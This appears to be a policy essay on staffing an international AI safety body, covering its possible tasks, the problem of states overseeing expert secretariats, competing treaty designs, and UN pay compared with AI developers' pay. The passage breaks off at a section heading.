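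*Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would do AI research in-house and also fund outside teams. It would need to employ many AI researchers, whereas CERN in 2019 had 83 research physicists among 2,660 staff. Its division of labour would be more like that of the European weather centre (ECMWF) than CERN's.

A third proposal is more directly about safety. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), with CERN as one of its models. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced AI systems. "Bring together" could mean hiring or hosting them. One drawback they considered was that the project might draw safety researchers away from developers, where they can influence how systems are built.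 Hosting would reduce this problem, since visitors keep their jobs, but most visitors would then come from developers and from countries that already have AI researchers.

A government that reads such a proposal should therefore check how much of the budget goes to staff. If the budget pays mainly for computers and buildings, the body will depend on experts employed elsewhere. If it pays for several hundred researchers, the body could supply expertise to states that have none. But it would first have to recruit those researchers, which would be harder for an AI safety body than it was for CERN or the European weather centre.

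CERN has an instrument that physicists cannot find anywhere else. Thousands of them travel to use it while their universities pay their salaries, so CERN does not have to compete on pay for most of the people who do its physics. The equivalent instruments in AI safety research are frontier AI systems and the computers they run on, and the developers own the best of both. A public computing centre would still attract university researchers, who often lack computing power and could do good work there on models that anyone can download. It would attract fewer researchers who want to study the newest systems, unless the developers agreed to make those systems available.

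Both bodies can also publish nearly everything they find. Young physicists at CMS build their careers on papers, and in October 2025 ECMWF opened its entire real-time catalogue of forecasts to the public. An AI safety body that discovered how to get round a system's safeguards would have to keep the method secret until the developer had fixed the flaw, and perhaps for longer. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing would find that hard to accept. The secrecy would also make it risky to admit visitors on anything like CERN's scale, because any of them could take the method home.

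Finally, neither body faced much commercial competition while it was establishing itself. CERN's research into particles such as the Higgs boson has no commercial market, and ECMWF had existed for almost half a century before large technology companies took a serious interest in global forecasting. An AI safety body would compete with companies for staff from the start. A physicist who leaves CMS for a company loses access to the LHC, whereas an AI safety researcher who leaves a public laboratory for a developer would probably get better access to the systems she studies.

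## Which tasks pooled staff could take over and which stay with member states

A secretariat for frontier AI could draft safety rules, test AI systems, inspect developers and their data centres, or report on the science. Each task leaves some work for governments, which a state without AI experts would find easy in some cases and very hard in others. Proposals often list these tasks together, as though pooled staff would do equally well at all of them.

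### Drafting safety rules

Most proposals for international AI rules begin with a compute threshold, so that the rules would apply only to systems trained with more than a certain number of calculations. More calculations tend to produce a more capable system, so the threshold roughly separates systems that might be dangerous from those that are probably harmless. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the proposals and found that the thresholds for oversight range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

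A secretariat could narrow this range of thresholds by testing systems of different sizes and reporting which ones can do serious harm. Testing could not fully settle the choice, because a low threshold catches more dangerous systems but also burdens more harmless ones, and governments will weigh these effects differently. A country that hopes to build its own AI industry may want a high threshold, while one that buys all its systems from abroad may want a low one. International staff therefore cannot write a delegate's instructions, which have to come from the delegate's own government.

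The official who writes the instruction needs to know what would follow from each threshold, but she does not need to be able to test a system herself. She could learn the consequences from the secretariat if its papers compared several thresholds instead of recommending one. A rule requiring staff to make these comparisons would require few extra resources and would leave small states with a real choice.

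The threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet at least once a year to revise it, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Few governments could consult their ministries, instruct a delegate and vote six times a year, so in practice the staff would have to revise the threshold between meetings. The European Union's AI Act already leaves such revisions to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.

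At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, staff organise the work, but panels of outside experts nominated by governments and industry bodies develop most of the standards. A commission of aviation specialists reviews each draft, governments comment on it, and ICAO's Council adopts it by a two-thirds majority. A country that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO.

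A state with no aircraft engineers can accept standards written by other countries' engineers, partly because those engineers fly in the same aircraft. It might similarly accept a British proposal for the network break-in test, since British banks use much the same software as its own banks. But the countries with the most AI experts also tend to have the developers, who would like the test to be easy. Aviation has the same conflict of interest, because the United States and France both build airliners, but an aviation standard that is too lenient eventually causes crashes that everyone hears about.

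After states adopt a rule, each still has to turn it into law. Each country's parliament must decide which authority will enforce the rule, what that authority may demand from companies, and how large the fines should be. Ho and colleagues expect international standards to spare national regulators much of the work of determining which safety measures are necessary. The remaining work mainly requires lawyers who know the national courts.

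### Testing AI systems

The EU's AI Office is the nearest thing to pooled staff for testing frontier AI. It supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on behalf of 27 member states. The EU budget pays its staff, who may not take instructions from any of those states. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers, access and evaluate their models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

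The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but many of them work on other matters such as robotics and health. Stan reported in July that the AI Safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, had 36 people, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put the number at 37. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, said it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Safety unit and a second unit that handles regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

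About 40 more contract posts may follow in 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from technology specialists, who would develop and run tests, and from lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Even if the Commission filled every post and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

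Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 150 people in early 2025, when the EU's whole AI Office had about 85, as the European Business Review noted in a complaint about understaffing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British institute has no law to enforce and does a good deal of research. But it suggests that sharing the cost among 27 states does not by itself produce a large staff. Sharing the cost may even keep the staff small, since no single government has much reason to fight for the budget.

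The AI Office spares most EU governments a task they could hardly perform themselves. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office oversees the companies that provide general-purpose models and the AI systems those companies build on their own models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. If a software firm in Lisbon builds a tool on an American model to help banks assess loans, the Portuguese authorities oversee the tool. Portugal therefore needs people who understand how its banks use AI, but it does not need anyone who can find out whether the underlying model could break into a computer network.

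Tests also leave much uncertain, even when the testers are competent. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities does not prove that a system is dangerous. A system may answer biology questions correctly and still be of little use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. So a government that receives a worrying test result has to decide what to do before anyone knows how large the danger is.

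In the EU, the Commission can make this decision for all member states. It can order a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw a model, because the member states had already given common institutions the right to make and enforce law. A UN body would not have that right unless a new treaty granted it, and each member would have to act alone on a bad test result. So although the AI Office is a good precedent for pooled testing, it is a poor precedent for acting on the results.

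Countries that already have testers can also share the work without a common employer. In 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to form a network of national AI institutes (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The British and American institutes had already committed to at least one joint test and said they would explore exchanging staff. In 2025 Singapore's institute led members of the network in testing two models in ten languages, including Swahili. A secretariat in one city would have needed speakers of all ten languages to judge the answers.

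Belfield suggests that the institutes could also specialise. One might study the inner workings of AI models while another tests whether they help people make biological weapons, and each would rely on the other for the subject it had given up. This would save money and preserve more expertise than a single central staff could. But a country with no institute has nothing to offer in exchange and depends on what the members choose to publish.

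### Inspecting developers and data centres

Inspection starts with requests for information, and the AI Office sent its first formal ones in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned model security, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

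A central staff has an advantage at this stage because it receives every developer's answers. If four companies describe how they stop a model under test from reaching the internet and a fifth says only that it follows good practice, the gap is easy to see. A national authority that had questioned only the fifth company might have missed it. Developers also benefit because they have to explain their security only once. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

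The next step is to check what happens in the data centres where developers train their systems. These need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Belfield estimates that international rules would have to cover only five to ten companies. He describes a method in which an auditor sends a coded query to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too late may be being used for an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, so the developer's secrets are fairly safe. Inspectors could also visit a data centre and check a few randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring.

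Most governments would have no such data centre at home. A central staff could tell them what was happening in other countries, much as the IAEA does with enrichment plants. Inspection may therefore be the task in which pooled staff could replace the most national expertise. It is also the task powerful states are most likely to object to. Belfield notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model for inspections.

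A less intrusive approach is to inspect governments instead of companies. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its own airlines and airports. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an organisation that would do the same for AI, certifying countries whose regulators meet an international standard. Belfield prefers an agency that monitors companies and their data centres directly, though he regards the difference as a matter of degree. With direct monitoring, a country needs fewer experts of its own but has to let foreigners into its most valuable data centres. If the international staff check only national regulators, every country with an AI developer still needs a regulator that can inspect that developer.

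In either case, governments have to give the inspectors a legal right of entry and act when the inspectors find something wrong. Belfield proposes that states stop selling advanced AI chips to any country that does not comply. Only a few places need to take part, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A small state would benefit from such a ban without doing anything itself, but it could not impose one if the chip producers declined to act or if one of them broke the rules.

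### Reporting on the science

The UN's scientific panel already reports on AI for every member state, with few staff of its own. Its 40 members come from universities, companies and civil society and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The work is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so their employers in effect pay for much of it. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. No country can have more than two members.

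The panel's secretariat is separate from the panel itself. The UN's digital office coordinates it, with members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, they arrange meetings and give other support when the panel asks for it, but do not direct the science. The secretariat is therefore not an example of pooled AI scientists.

The UN also does not review or approve the panel's findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government representatives go through key documents line by line with the scientists, as Ho and colleagues explain. A state without experts might well prefer the UN's method, because it would do badly in a line-by-line negotiation with states that have them. But under that method it also loses a chance to make the authors explain what they mean.

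Pooled staff could improve on the panel mainly by answering questions faster. The panel assesses existing research and presents a report once a year, though it may also write shorter briefs. A ministry that wants to know in February whether a new model has made bank fraud easier cannot wait for a report in July, and the panel's forty members, who have other jobs, can't be expected to answer every ministry's questions. A dozen full-time scientists in a secretariat could answer them for all the member states. They would have to follow new research closely, but they would not need the developers' permission for most of the work.

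Reporting is the easiest of the four tasks to hand over, because a state needs far less expertise to use a good summary of the science than to write one. The government would still need somebody who can ask a good question and apply the answer to local conditions. It would also need other advisers on military uses of AI, which lie outside the UN panel's mandate.

### Supervising experts without being one

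Suppose the secretariat wrongly reports that a new system has passed the break-in test. The staff may have made an honest mistake, or they may have been lenient with a developer they hope to work for. A delegate whose country has no experts of its own sees the same reassuring report in either case.

Political scientists treat delegation as a problem between a principal, who assigns a task, and an agent, who performs it. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins and colleagues apply this idea to states and the international organisations they create. States delegate partly because the organisation knows more than they do, but that also makes it hard to control. They can give it precise instructions, demand reports, choose its director carefully, have another body check its work, or cut its budget. Most of these measures are of little use unless someone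 can judge the quality of the work.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that experts also influence what states see as the problem. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) developed models that traced a country's trouble in paying for its imports to its domestic policies. The conditions on IMF loans then reached further into those policies. This could happen without anyone deceiving the member states, because the staff were the people who knew how to analyse the problem.

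An AI secretariat that hired mainly computer security experts would be good at finding systems that can break into networks, but it might come to treat AI safety as largely a matter of break-ins. A delegate worried about how models perform in her country's languages could then struggle to get the subject on the agenda. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

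Staff can also fail to pass on what they know. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force in Rwanda reported an informant's warning that militias were preparing to kill Tutsis on a large scale. Secretariat officials told him to inform Rwanda's president and the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. They did not inform the Security Council, whose smaller members, such as New Zealand and the Czech Republic, had no embassies in Rwanda and depended on the Secretariat's briefings. The delegates could have understood the warning without special training, but they needed a rule that obliged the staff to send it to all of them.

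These objections are serious, but they may also apply to arrangements that governments already rely on. Non-experts supervise experts in every government, and ministers do not normally check their medicines regulator's calculations. Even the AI Office has a generalist in charge of specialists. Matthieu Delescluse, who in January became the first permanent head of its AI Safety unit in about a year and a half, spent much of his career on telecommunications policy and has no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. He does have a doctorate in neuroscience, though, and he can question his staff every day, which a delegate who attends two meetings a year cannot do.

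Small states also rely on international staff whose expertise they could not match, and they have often done so successfully where somebody other than the small state was likely to notice bad work. Weather services soon see whether a forecast was right, and rival powers' laboratories could expose a mistake by the IAEA. ICAO's standards apply to the countries whose experts write them, and accidents reveal some of the faults.

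In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. It can examine their work regularly, like a police patrol, or wait for the people affected to complain, like a fire brigade waiting for an alarm. They argued that Congress often does better to wait for complaints. This is encouraging for a small state, which could never regularly examine an expert secretariat's work but might recognise a complaint about it.

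The difficulty in AI is that overly strict tests would be reported more reliably than lenient ones. A developer will complain at once if the break-in test is too strict, with excellent engineers and lawyers to support the complaint. It has no reason to report a test that is too lenient, and the bank that might suffer does not know about the flaw. Someone needs both the skill and the motive to find lenient tests. The national AI institutes have the skill, though a government with a large AI industry may not want its institute to use it.

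The EU can also learn about problems through a whistleblower tool and a panel of 60 independent experts that supports both the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the AI Office if it thinks a model poses a serious risk. The arrangement is too new to show whether it works, but it gives governments without their own experts a place to seek advice.

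A treaty could give every member the right to demand a second test by a national AI institute of its choice. The secretariat would have to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its work, and the developer would have to give the second team access. This right would probably help a small state more than a seat on the governing board, although the state would still need someone at home who knows when to ask for a second test.

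### How much three agency designs would leave to their staff

One draft treaty would give its staff unusual freedom. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 15 states and a Technical Secretariat. The secretariat would start with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them, and controlling research. Its Director-General could immediately change limits such as the compute threshold, the size of the data centres the treaty covers, and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk.

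An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. If the Council failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members voting would decide. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would have permanent seats, so at least some members would have experts to consult. The ten elected members would have at most 30 days to decide, which is not long for a government that has to find an adviser first. The time limit protects them if the staff do too much, but not if the staff overlook a new danger and change nothing, because no vote takes place and nobody may notice the mistake.

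Belfield would start with the national AI institutes, which would test new models, compare their methods and gradually turn the best practices into international standards. An International AI Agency would come later to maintain the standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. Before then, he would give the international AI summits a small permanent secretariat, because each host government now provides its own. The secretariat would carry work over from one summit to the next and check whether developers had kept their promises.

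This design needs fewer pooled staff at the start, and the institutes would keep supplying much of the knowledge. It would do less for states without an institute. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Excluding China would make agreement easier but remove a rival with good reason to look for mistakes. A variant by Scholefield and colleagues would let the network of institutes itself pause development of a system with unacceptable risks. States without an institute would then depend on foreign testers to decide whether to pause a system as well as to test it.

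Ho and colleagues divide the work among four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would report on the science, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to AI. The fourth is the CERN-like AI Safety Project. The Commission could work with visiting scientists, much like the UN panel, while an organisation that inspected data centres would need permanent staff. Ho and colleagues expect international standard-setting to be slow, and suggest that the Governance Organization work with expert bodies that can move faster. Those bodies would presumably draw on existing national institutes and the developers.

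The proposed Superintelligence Agency would give a government without AI experts the most help and the least control. Belfield's agency would leave more power with states, but mainly with those that have institutes. A sensible compromise might let pooled staff change technical limits quickly, as the draft treaty does, while national institutes outside the secretariat repeat some of the staff's tests.

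### Which tasks a state could hand over

In the table below, "replaceable" means that a state could rely on pooled staff without having its own AI experts. "Shareable" means that pooled staff could do much of the work, but national experts from at least some countries would need to contribute or check it. "National" means that each government concerned has to do the work itself. Even replaceable tasks are safe to hand over only while some other states keep experts who would notice a mistake.

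| Task | What pooled staff could do | What a government must still do | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the technical text of a safety rule | Write the text and try it out | Comment, or find an expert who will | Shareable |
| Decide how much risk a rule should allow | Set out several options and their consequences | Choose one and instruct its delegate | National |
| Turn the rule into law | Supply a model law | Choose an authority, its powers and the penalties | National, except where a body such as the EU makes law for its members |
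| Test for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as network break-ins | Run the test once for all members | Read the result and know its limits | Replaceable |
| Test in local languages and conditions | Provide the method and computing power | Find people who know the language and the setting | Shareable |
| Find out what foreign developers and data centres are doing | Compare documents, monitor chips and visit sites | Read the findings | Replaceable |
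| Give inspectors access to developers at home | Agree on procedures that protect secrets | Grant the right of entry and enforce it | National |
| Report on the science | Summarise research and answer questions | Ask the questions and apply the answers at home | Replaceable |
| Challenge the staff's findings | Publish methods and keep records | Notice a warning and ask another institute to repeat the test | Shareable |
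| Act on a bad result | Warn every member at the same time | Decide whether to restrict the system, and do so | National, except where a body such as the EU can act for its members |

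## Paying specialists whom AI developers also want

Developers pay a lot for people who can write a good network break-in test, and the secretariat would have to hire the same people. An AI body inside the UN would normally have to use the UN common system, the shared pay scales and employment rules that also apply at the IAEA. These rules would limit what it could offer, even if its members were willing to spend more.

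### How the UN sets pay

UN pay follows the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations and requires salaries high enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid civil service. In practice that country is the United States. The UN aims to pay its professionals in New York 10 to 20% more, net of tax, than the US government pays officials in similar jobs in Washington, after adjusting for living costs. UN officials call this pay gap the margin.

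The principle doesn't help much with AI researchers, because it compares UN pay with a national government's pay. If the US government pays a researcher a third of what a developer would, the UN can follow the principle exactly and still offer far less than the developer.

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates pay in the common system, tries to keep the margin within its range. *Post adjustment classification memo for February 2026* (Pagan, 2026) describes a February pay rise in New York as part of this effort. In July the ICSC decided to study the margin until July 2028 and to freeze net pay in New York in the meantime. *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (FICSA, 2026) warns that the freeze will affect purchasing power throughout the system, because New York is its base. FICSA is a federation of staff associations and can be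 expected to oppose a freeze, but the freeze would also affect an AI body that started hiring in 2027.

A mid-career specialist would probably be a P-4, a grade that normally requires at least seven years' experience. Staff move up through the grade's 13 steps over time. At step VI the gross base salary is $122,691, according to ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. The UN deducts a "staff assessment" in place of national income tax, at 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the remaining $22,691. This comes to $27,307 and leaves $95,384.

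The UN then adds a post adjustment for the cost of living, a percentage of net base salary that varies by duty station. From April 2026 it was 54.2% in Austria and 89.4% in Switzerland (Balde, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026*). The pension contribution in the table below comes from an example for the same grade and step in *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (Pagan, 2026).

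| P-4, step VI, US dollars a year | Vienna | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Net base salary | 95,384 | 95,384 |
| Post adjustment | 51,698 | 85,273 |
| **Net pay** | **147,082** | **180,657** |
| Pension contribution | −16,968 | −16,968 |
| Take-home pay before health insurance | 130,114 | 163,689 |

Net pay in Vienna ranges from about $133,000 at the bottom step to $167,000 at the top. An official with a dependent spouse gets another 6%, or about $8,800 in Vienna. Most member states do not tax UN salaries. The United States taxes its citizens' UN salaries, but the UN reimburses them.

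Increases in the base scale do not necessarily raise take-home pay. When the scale rose by 1.6% in January 2026, the ICSC cut the post adjustment to match, on what it calls a "no loss, no gain" basis. In Pagan's example, a P-4 in Paris takes home €10,072 a month before the change and €10,079 after it.

UN staff who work abroad also receive allowances, the largest of which is often the education grant for their children. FICSA says the ICSC wants to keep the grant for university years and let parents use those years of funding for early childhood education instead. If the General Assembly agrees, the new package will take effect on 1 July 2027. The grant is valuable to an engineer with three children, but the people who test frontier AI are often young, and it is worth nothing to those without children.

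The grades also disadvantage young specialists. A researcher with three years' experience may already be among the best in the world at breaking an AI system's safeguards, but UN rules would normally put her at P-2, which starts at about $86,000 net in Vienna, because P-3 requires five years. The experience requirement lowers this group's pay more than any other part of the system does, and changing it would cost little.

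### What other employers pay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. More than half of the highest figure was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. A researcher on £110,000 keeps about £72,000 after income tax and national insurance, or about $98,000 at $1.35 to the pound. A UN P-4 in Vienna takes home $147,000, about 50% more, although that net figure is almost the same as the researcher's salary before tax.

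At the EU AI Office, contract staff at graduate level start at roughly €4,000 to €4,500 a month, and people with long experience start higher. Those who move to Brussels from another country usually get a 16% expatriation allowance, which more than covers the EU's own tax at this level. CERN has recently advertised research fellowships at about 6,300 to 7,000 Swiss francs a month, net of tax. These posts are for people near the start of their careers, so they compare better with a P-2 than with a P-4.

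Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in 2025 with salaries between $315,000 and $560,000. US employers must report base pay when they apply for visas for foreign staff. In filings from early 2025, Business Insider found average pay of about $390,000 for technical staff at Anthropic and $290,000 at OpenAI, though both samples were small. These figures exclude shares.

| Post | Salary before tax, US dollars | After tax, before pension | Shares |
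|---|---|---|---|
| UN P-4, step VI, Vienna | Exempt from most national taxes | 147,000 | None |
| UN P-4, step VI, Geneva | Exempt from most national taxes | 181,000 | None |
| AISI, £110,000 | 149,000 | 98,000 | None |
| AISI, £145,000 | 196,000 | 120,000 | None |
| EU AI Office, starting contract staff | 56,000–63,000 | Similar or slightly higher, with the expatriation allowance | None |
| CERN research fellow | Net salary only | 95,000–105,000 | None |
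| Developer in San Francisco, $400,000 | 400,000 | About 240,000 | Often worth more than the salary |

In cash alone, the gap between what the UN and an AI developer pay is smaller than most people would expect. An unmarried researcher earning $400,000 in San Francisco keeps about $240,000 after federal, state and payroll taxes. At the UN's P-4 grade, she would take home 61% of that $240,000 in Vienna and 75% in Geneva.

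Shares make the difference much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards raise the average, and employees of a private company cannot always sell their shares when they want to. But even a researcher receiving a fifth of the average would get $300,000 a year in shares, twice the net pay of a P-4 in Vienna.

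For pooled staff, the pay comparison with AISI may matter more than the one with developers. A UN body could offer British testers a large pay rise, and most EU AI Office staff a larger one, while still looking unattractive to developers' employees. It would then recruit heavily from national AI institutes. Those institutes are supposed to repeat its tests and notice its mistakes, so hiring many of their staff could weaken the main check on its work.

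### Whether money is the obstacle

Suppose that the secretariat needs 150 technical staff, about as many people as AISI had in early 2025.

| Total cost per person | Cost of 150 staff a year | Share of the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $30 million | 6% |
| $400,000 | $60 million | 12% |
| $1 million | $150 million | 29% |

The percentages use January's exchange rate of €0.858 to the dollar, which makes the IAEA's regular budget worth $515 million. Its total resources for 2026 are €759 million, or about $885 million, including voluntary contributions it still has to find. Of its operational regular budget, €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. Paying 150 AI specialists $1 million each would cost three quarters of that. None of the three figures includes computing power or offices.

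The $200,000 budget is roughly enough to pay for a P-4 in Vienna on ordinary terms. The net salary is $147,082, and the employer's pension contribution, which is twice the employee's, adds about $34,000. That leaves about $19,000 for health insurance, the education grant and moving costs. UN pensions are generous because the fund calculates them on a notional salary well above the real one. For a P-4 one pay point beyond the top step, the gross base salary is $144,086 but the pensionable figure is $259,749, according to the ICSC. A researcher who stays for two years benefits little from such a pension.

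With $60 million a year, a tax-exempt body employing 150 people would have $400,000 per person. It could pay each of them about $320,000 net and keep $80,000 for everything else. A developer in California would have to offer a salary of about $550,000 to match this after tax. The body could therefore pay its staff more cash than they would typically get at a developer, though it could not offer them shares.

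UN rules prevent a secretariat from matching what AI developers pay. The highest salary on the UN scale, that of an under-secretary-general, would be about $267,000 net in Vienna. A secretariat could promote a few brilliant testers to director, the highest grade below the two most senior ranks, but even at the top step they would earn only about $237,000. Other managers would also ask why someone with no staff to manage had that rank.

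The cost would also be small for most governments. Under the UN's scale of contributions, the poorest members pay 0.001% of the budget, which would be $600 of a $60 million annual budget. But the United States and China together pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget. If neither joined, everyone else's contributions would have to rise by about 70% to raise the same amount.

Pay rules are therefore a more direct obstacle than money, at least up to $60 million, though the two are harder to separate politically. The governments that would pay for the AI body have just frozen the IAEA's budget in cash terms, and FICSA says that cuts to the UN system's workforce saved more than a billion dollars in 2025 alone. A delegate who voted for those cuts may be embarrassed to approve salaries of $320,000, even if she thinks they are necessary.

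The secretariat could pay the higher rates to only some of its staff. If 30 of the 150 have skills that developers compete for and cost $1 million each, and the other 120 cost $200,000 each, the total is $54 million, compared with $60 million if everyone cost $400,000. The drawback is that two people could run the same test for very different pay.

Offering $1 million per person would not reliably outbid AI developers, because OpenAI's average stock award alone was larger. A public body can make the financial sacrifice tolerable for more people, but it still needs recruits willing to make it.

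### Why people accept less, and how long they stay

Some well-known researchers have made this choice. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. AISI tries to attract such people by stressing in its job adverts that it influences governments and has access to models before release.

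Some specialists may also join because they worry about the technology, and they may care less about pay. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said in early September that AI developers believed their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July made similar comments, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A secretariat that hired many such people would have to show that their views did not determine its test results, much as it would with former employees who still favoured a developer.

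Past earnings also help with recruitment. A researcher who spent three years at a developer may own enough shares to take a public salary without hardship. But those shares give her a financial interest in the company, which makes it hard to assign her to test its systems. The secretariat could tell her to sell, but she may be unable to sell shares in a private company for months or years.

AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and grew quickly over the following months. This suggests that a public body with its own pay allowances, an interesting mandate and a London office can recruit quickly. Growth is very weak evidence of how long people stay, because an institute that hires 100 people and loses 30 grows by 70, the same as one that hires 75 and loses five.

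National AI institutes publish much less about departures than about hiring, so the evidence on retention is mostly individual cases. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 after about a year, shortly after the change of government, and later joined Anthropic. Her departure may have had little to do with pay. Her post was also political as well as technical, so her case is weak evidence of how long a tester would stay.

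An average of 11% of the IAEA's professionals left each year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, which gives a rough lower limit for turnover. At that rate, a staff of 150 would have to replace about 16 people a year. AI specialists would probably leave faster, since few nuclear inspectors can triple their income by changing employers. A founding treaty should require the secretariat to publish departures by grade and next employer. This would cost almost nothing and give members early warning of a pay problem.

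### Higher pay inside the common system

The common system has one pay scale for all professions. The ICSC has considered "special occupational rates" for scarce technical skills, but a machine learning specialist still gets the same basic pay as a lawyer or translator of the same grade.

The one exception is a recruitment incentive, which a 2015 General Assembly resolution lets organisations pay to experts in highly specialised fields when they cannot otherwise attract suitable people. It can be up to 25% of annual net base salary for each year of the appointment. For a P-4 at step VI this is $23,846 a year, which would raise net pay in Vienna to about $171,000. Organisations appear to have used the incentive very little.

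The incentive is worth using because it needs no new agreement among states. It narrows the cash gap with the San Francisco researcher from $93,000 to $69,000 but doesn't make up for the researcher's shares. The percentage applies only to base salary, not the post adjustment, so total pay rises by just 16%.

The current review of UN pay could in principle go further. FICSA wants it to give organisations some flexibility and help them attract and retain talent. But the Assembly has also asked the ICSC to contain costs, and a separate scale for AI specialists would invite similar requests from agencies that struggle to hire doctors, pilots or cybersecurity staff. An AI body that depends on such a scale probably won't have it when it opens.

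### A body outside the common system

States can avoid the problem by giving the new body its own pay scale. CERN and ECMWF both work outside the UN common system. The World Trade Organization, whose predecessor followed UN pay, introduced its own pay and pension arrangements at the end of the 1990s. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund also set their own salaries, which they compare with those at both private and public employers.

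The World Bank and the IMF can pay high salaries partly because they earn income from lending and do not need to ask governments to fund every salary. Rich countries also hold most of the votes in both. An AI body that paid like the World Bank but was funded by compulsory contributions would have to defend its salaries every year to member governments whose own officials earn far less.

Independence also creates practical problems. The body would need its own pension arrangements or an agreement with the UN's pension fund, and it would have to persuade IAEA or UN staff to give up familiar employment terms. It would also draw staff away from those organisations. An IAEA computer security specialist earning $147,000 would have a strong reason to apply for the same work at $320,000, perhaps in the same city.

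Hiring Americans would pose a further difficulty if the United States did not join, because it would have no reason to help reimburse the tax on their salaries. The body would have to pay that tax itself or accept that its offer was worth less to Americans, who are a large share of the people it wants to hire.

Even so, a separate pay scale is the only one of these remedies that would let the pool compete to hire experienced people as its own employees. The founding states should agree on the scale at the start. Once 150 people have joined on UN terms, paying only newcomers more would be unfair to existing staff, and raising everyone's pay would look like a windfall.

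### Short appointments

A researcher may accept half her usual income for two years even if she would not accept it for ten. Short appointments also suit AI work because experience with 2026 systems may be of limited use in 2030.

Short appointments require constant recruitment. A secretariat of 150 has to replace 75 people a year if they stay for two years on average, and 30 if they stay for five. Suppose a newcomer needs six months, the length of the IAEA's course for new inspectors, before she can run tests on her own. With two-year appointments, staff would spend a quarter of their working time learning the job, so 150 of them would do the work of about 112 trained people. With five-year appointments, they would do the work of 135.

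A tester who knows that she will need a new job next year may also hesitate to offend a likely employer. Even if she is honest, it may seem reasonable to her to rerun a doubtful test in the hope that the system passes. The secretariat could bar staff, for a year after they leave, from joining any developer they have tested, but it would have to pay them for that year or many good candidates would not apply. For 75 people at $147,000, this would cost about $11 million a year, more than a third of the $30 million budget.

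### Staff lent by developers

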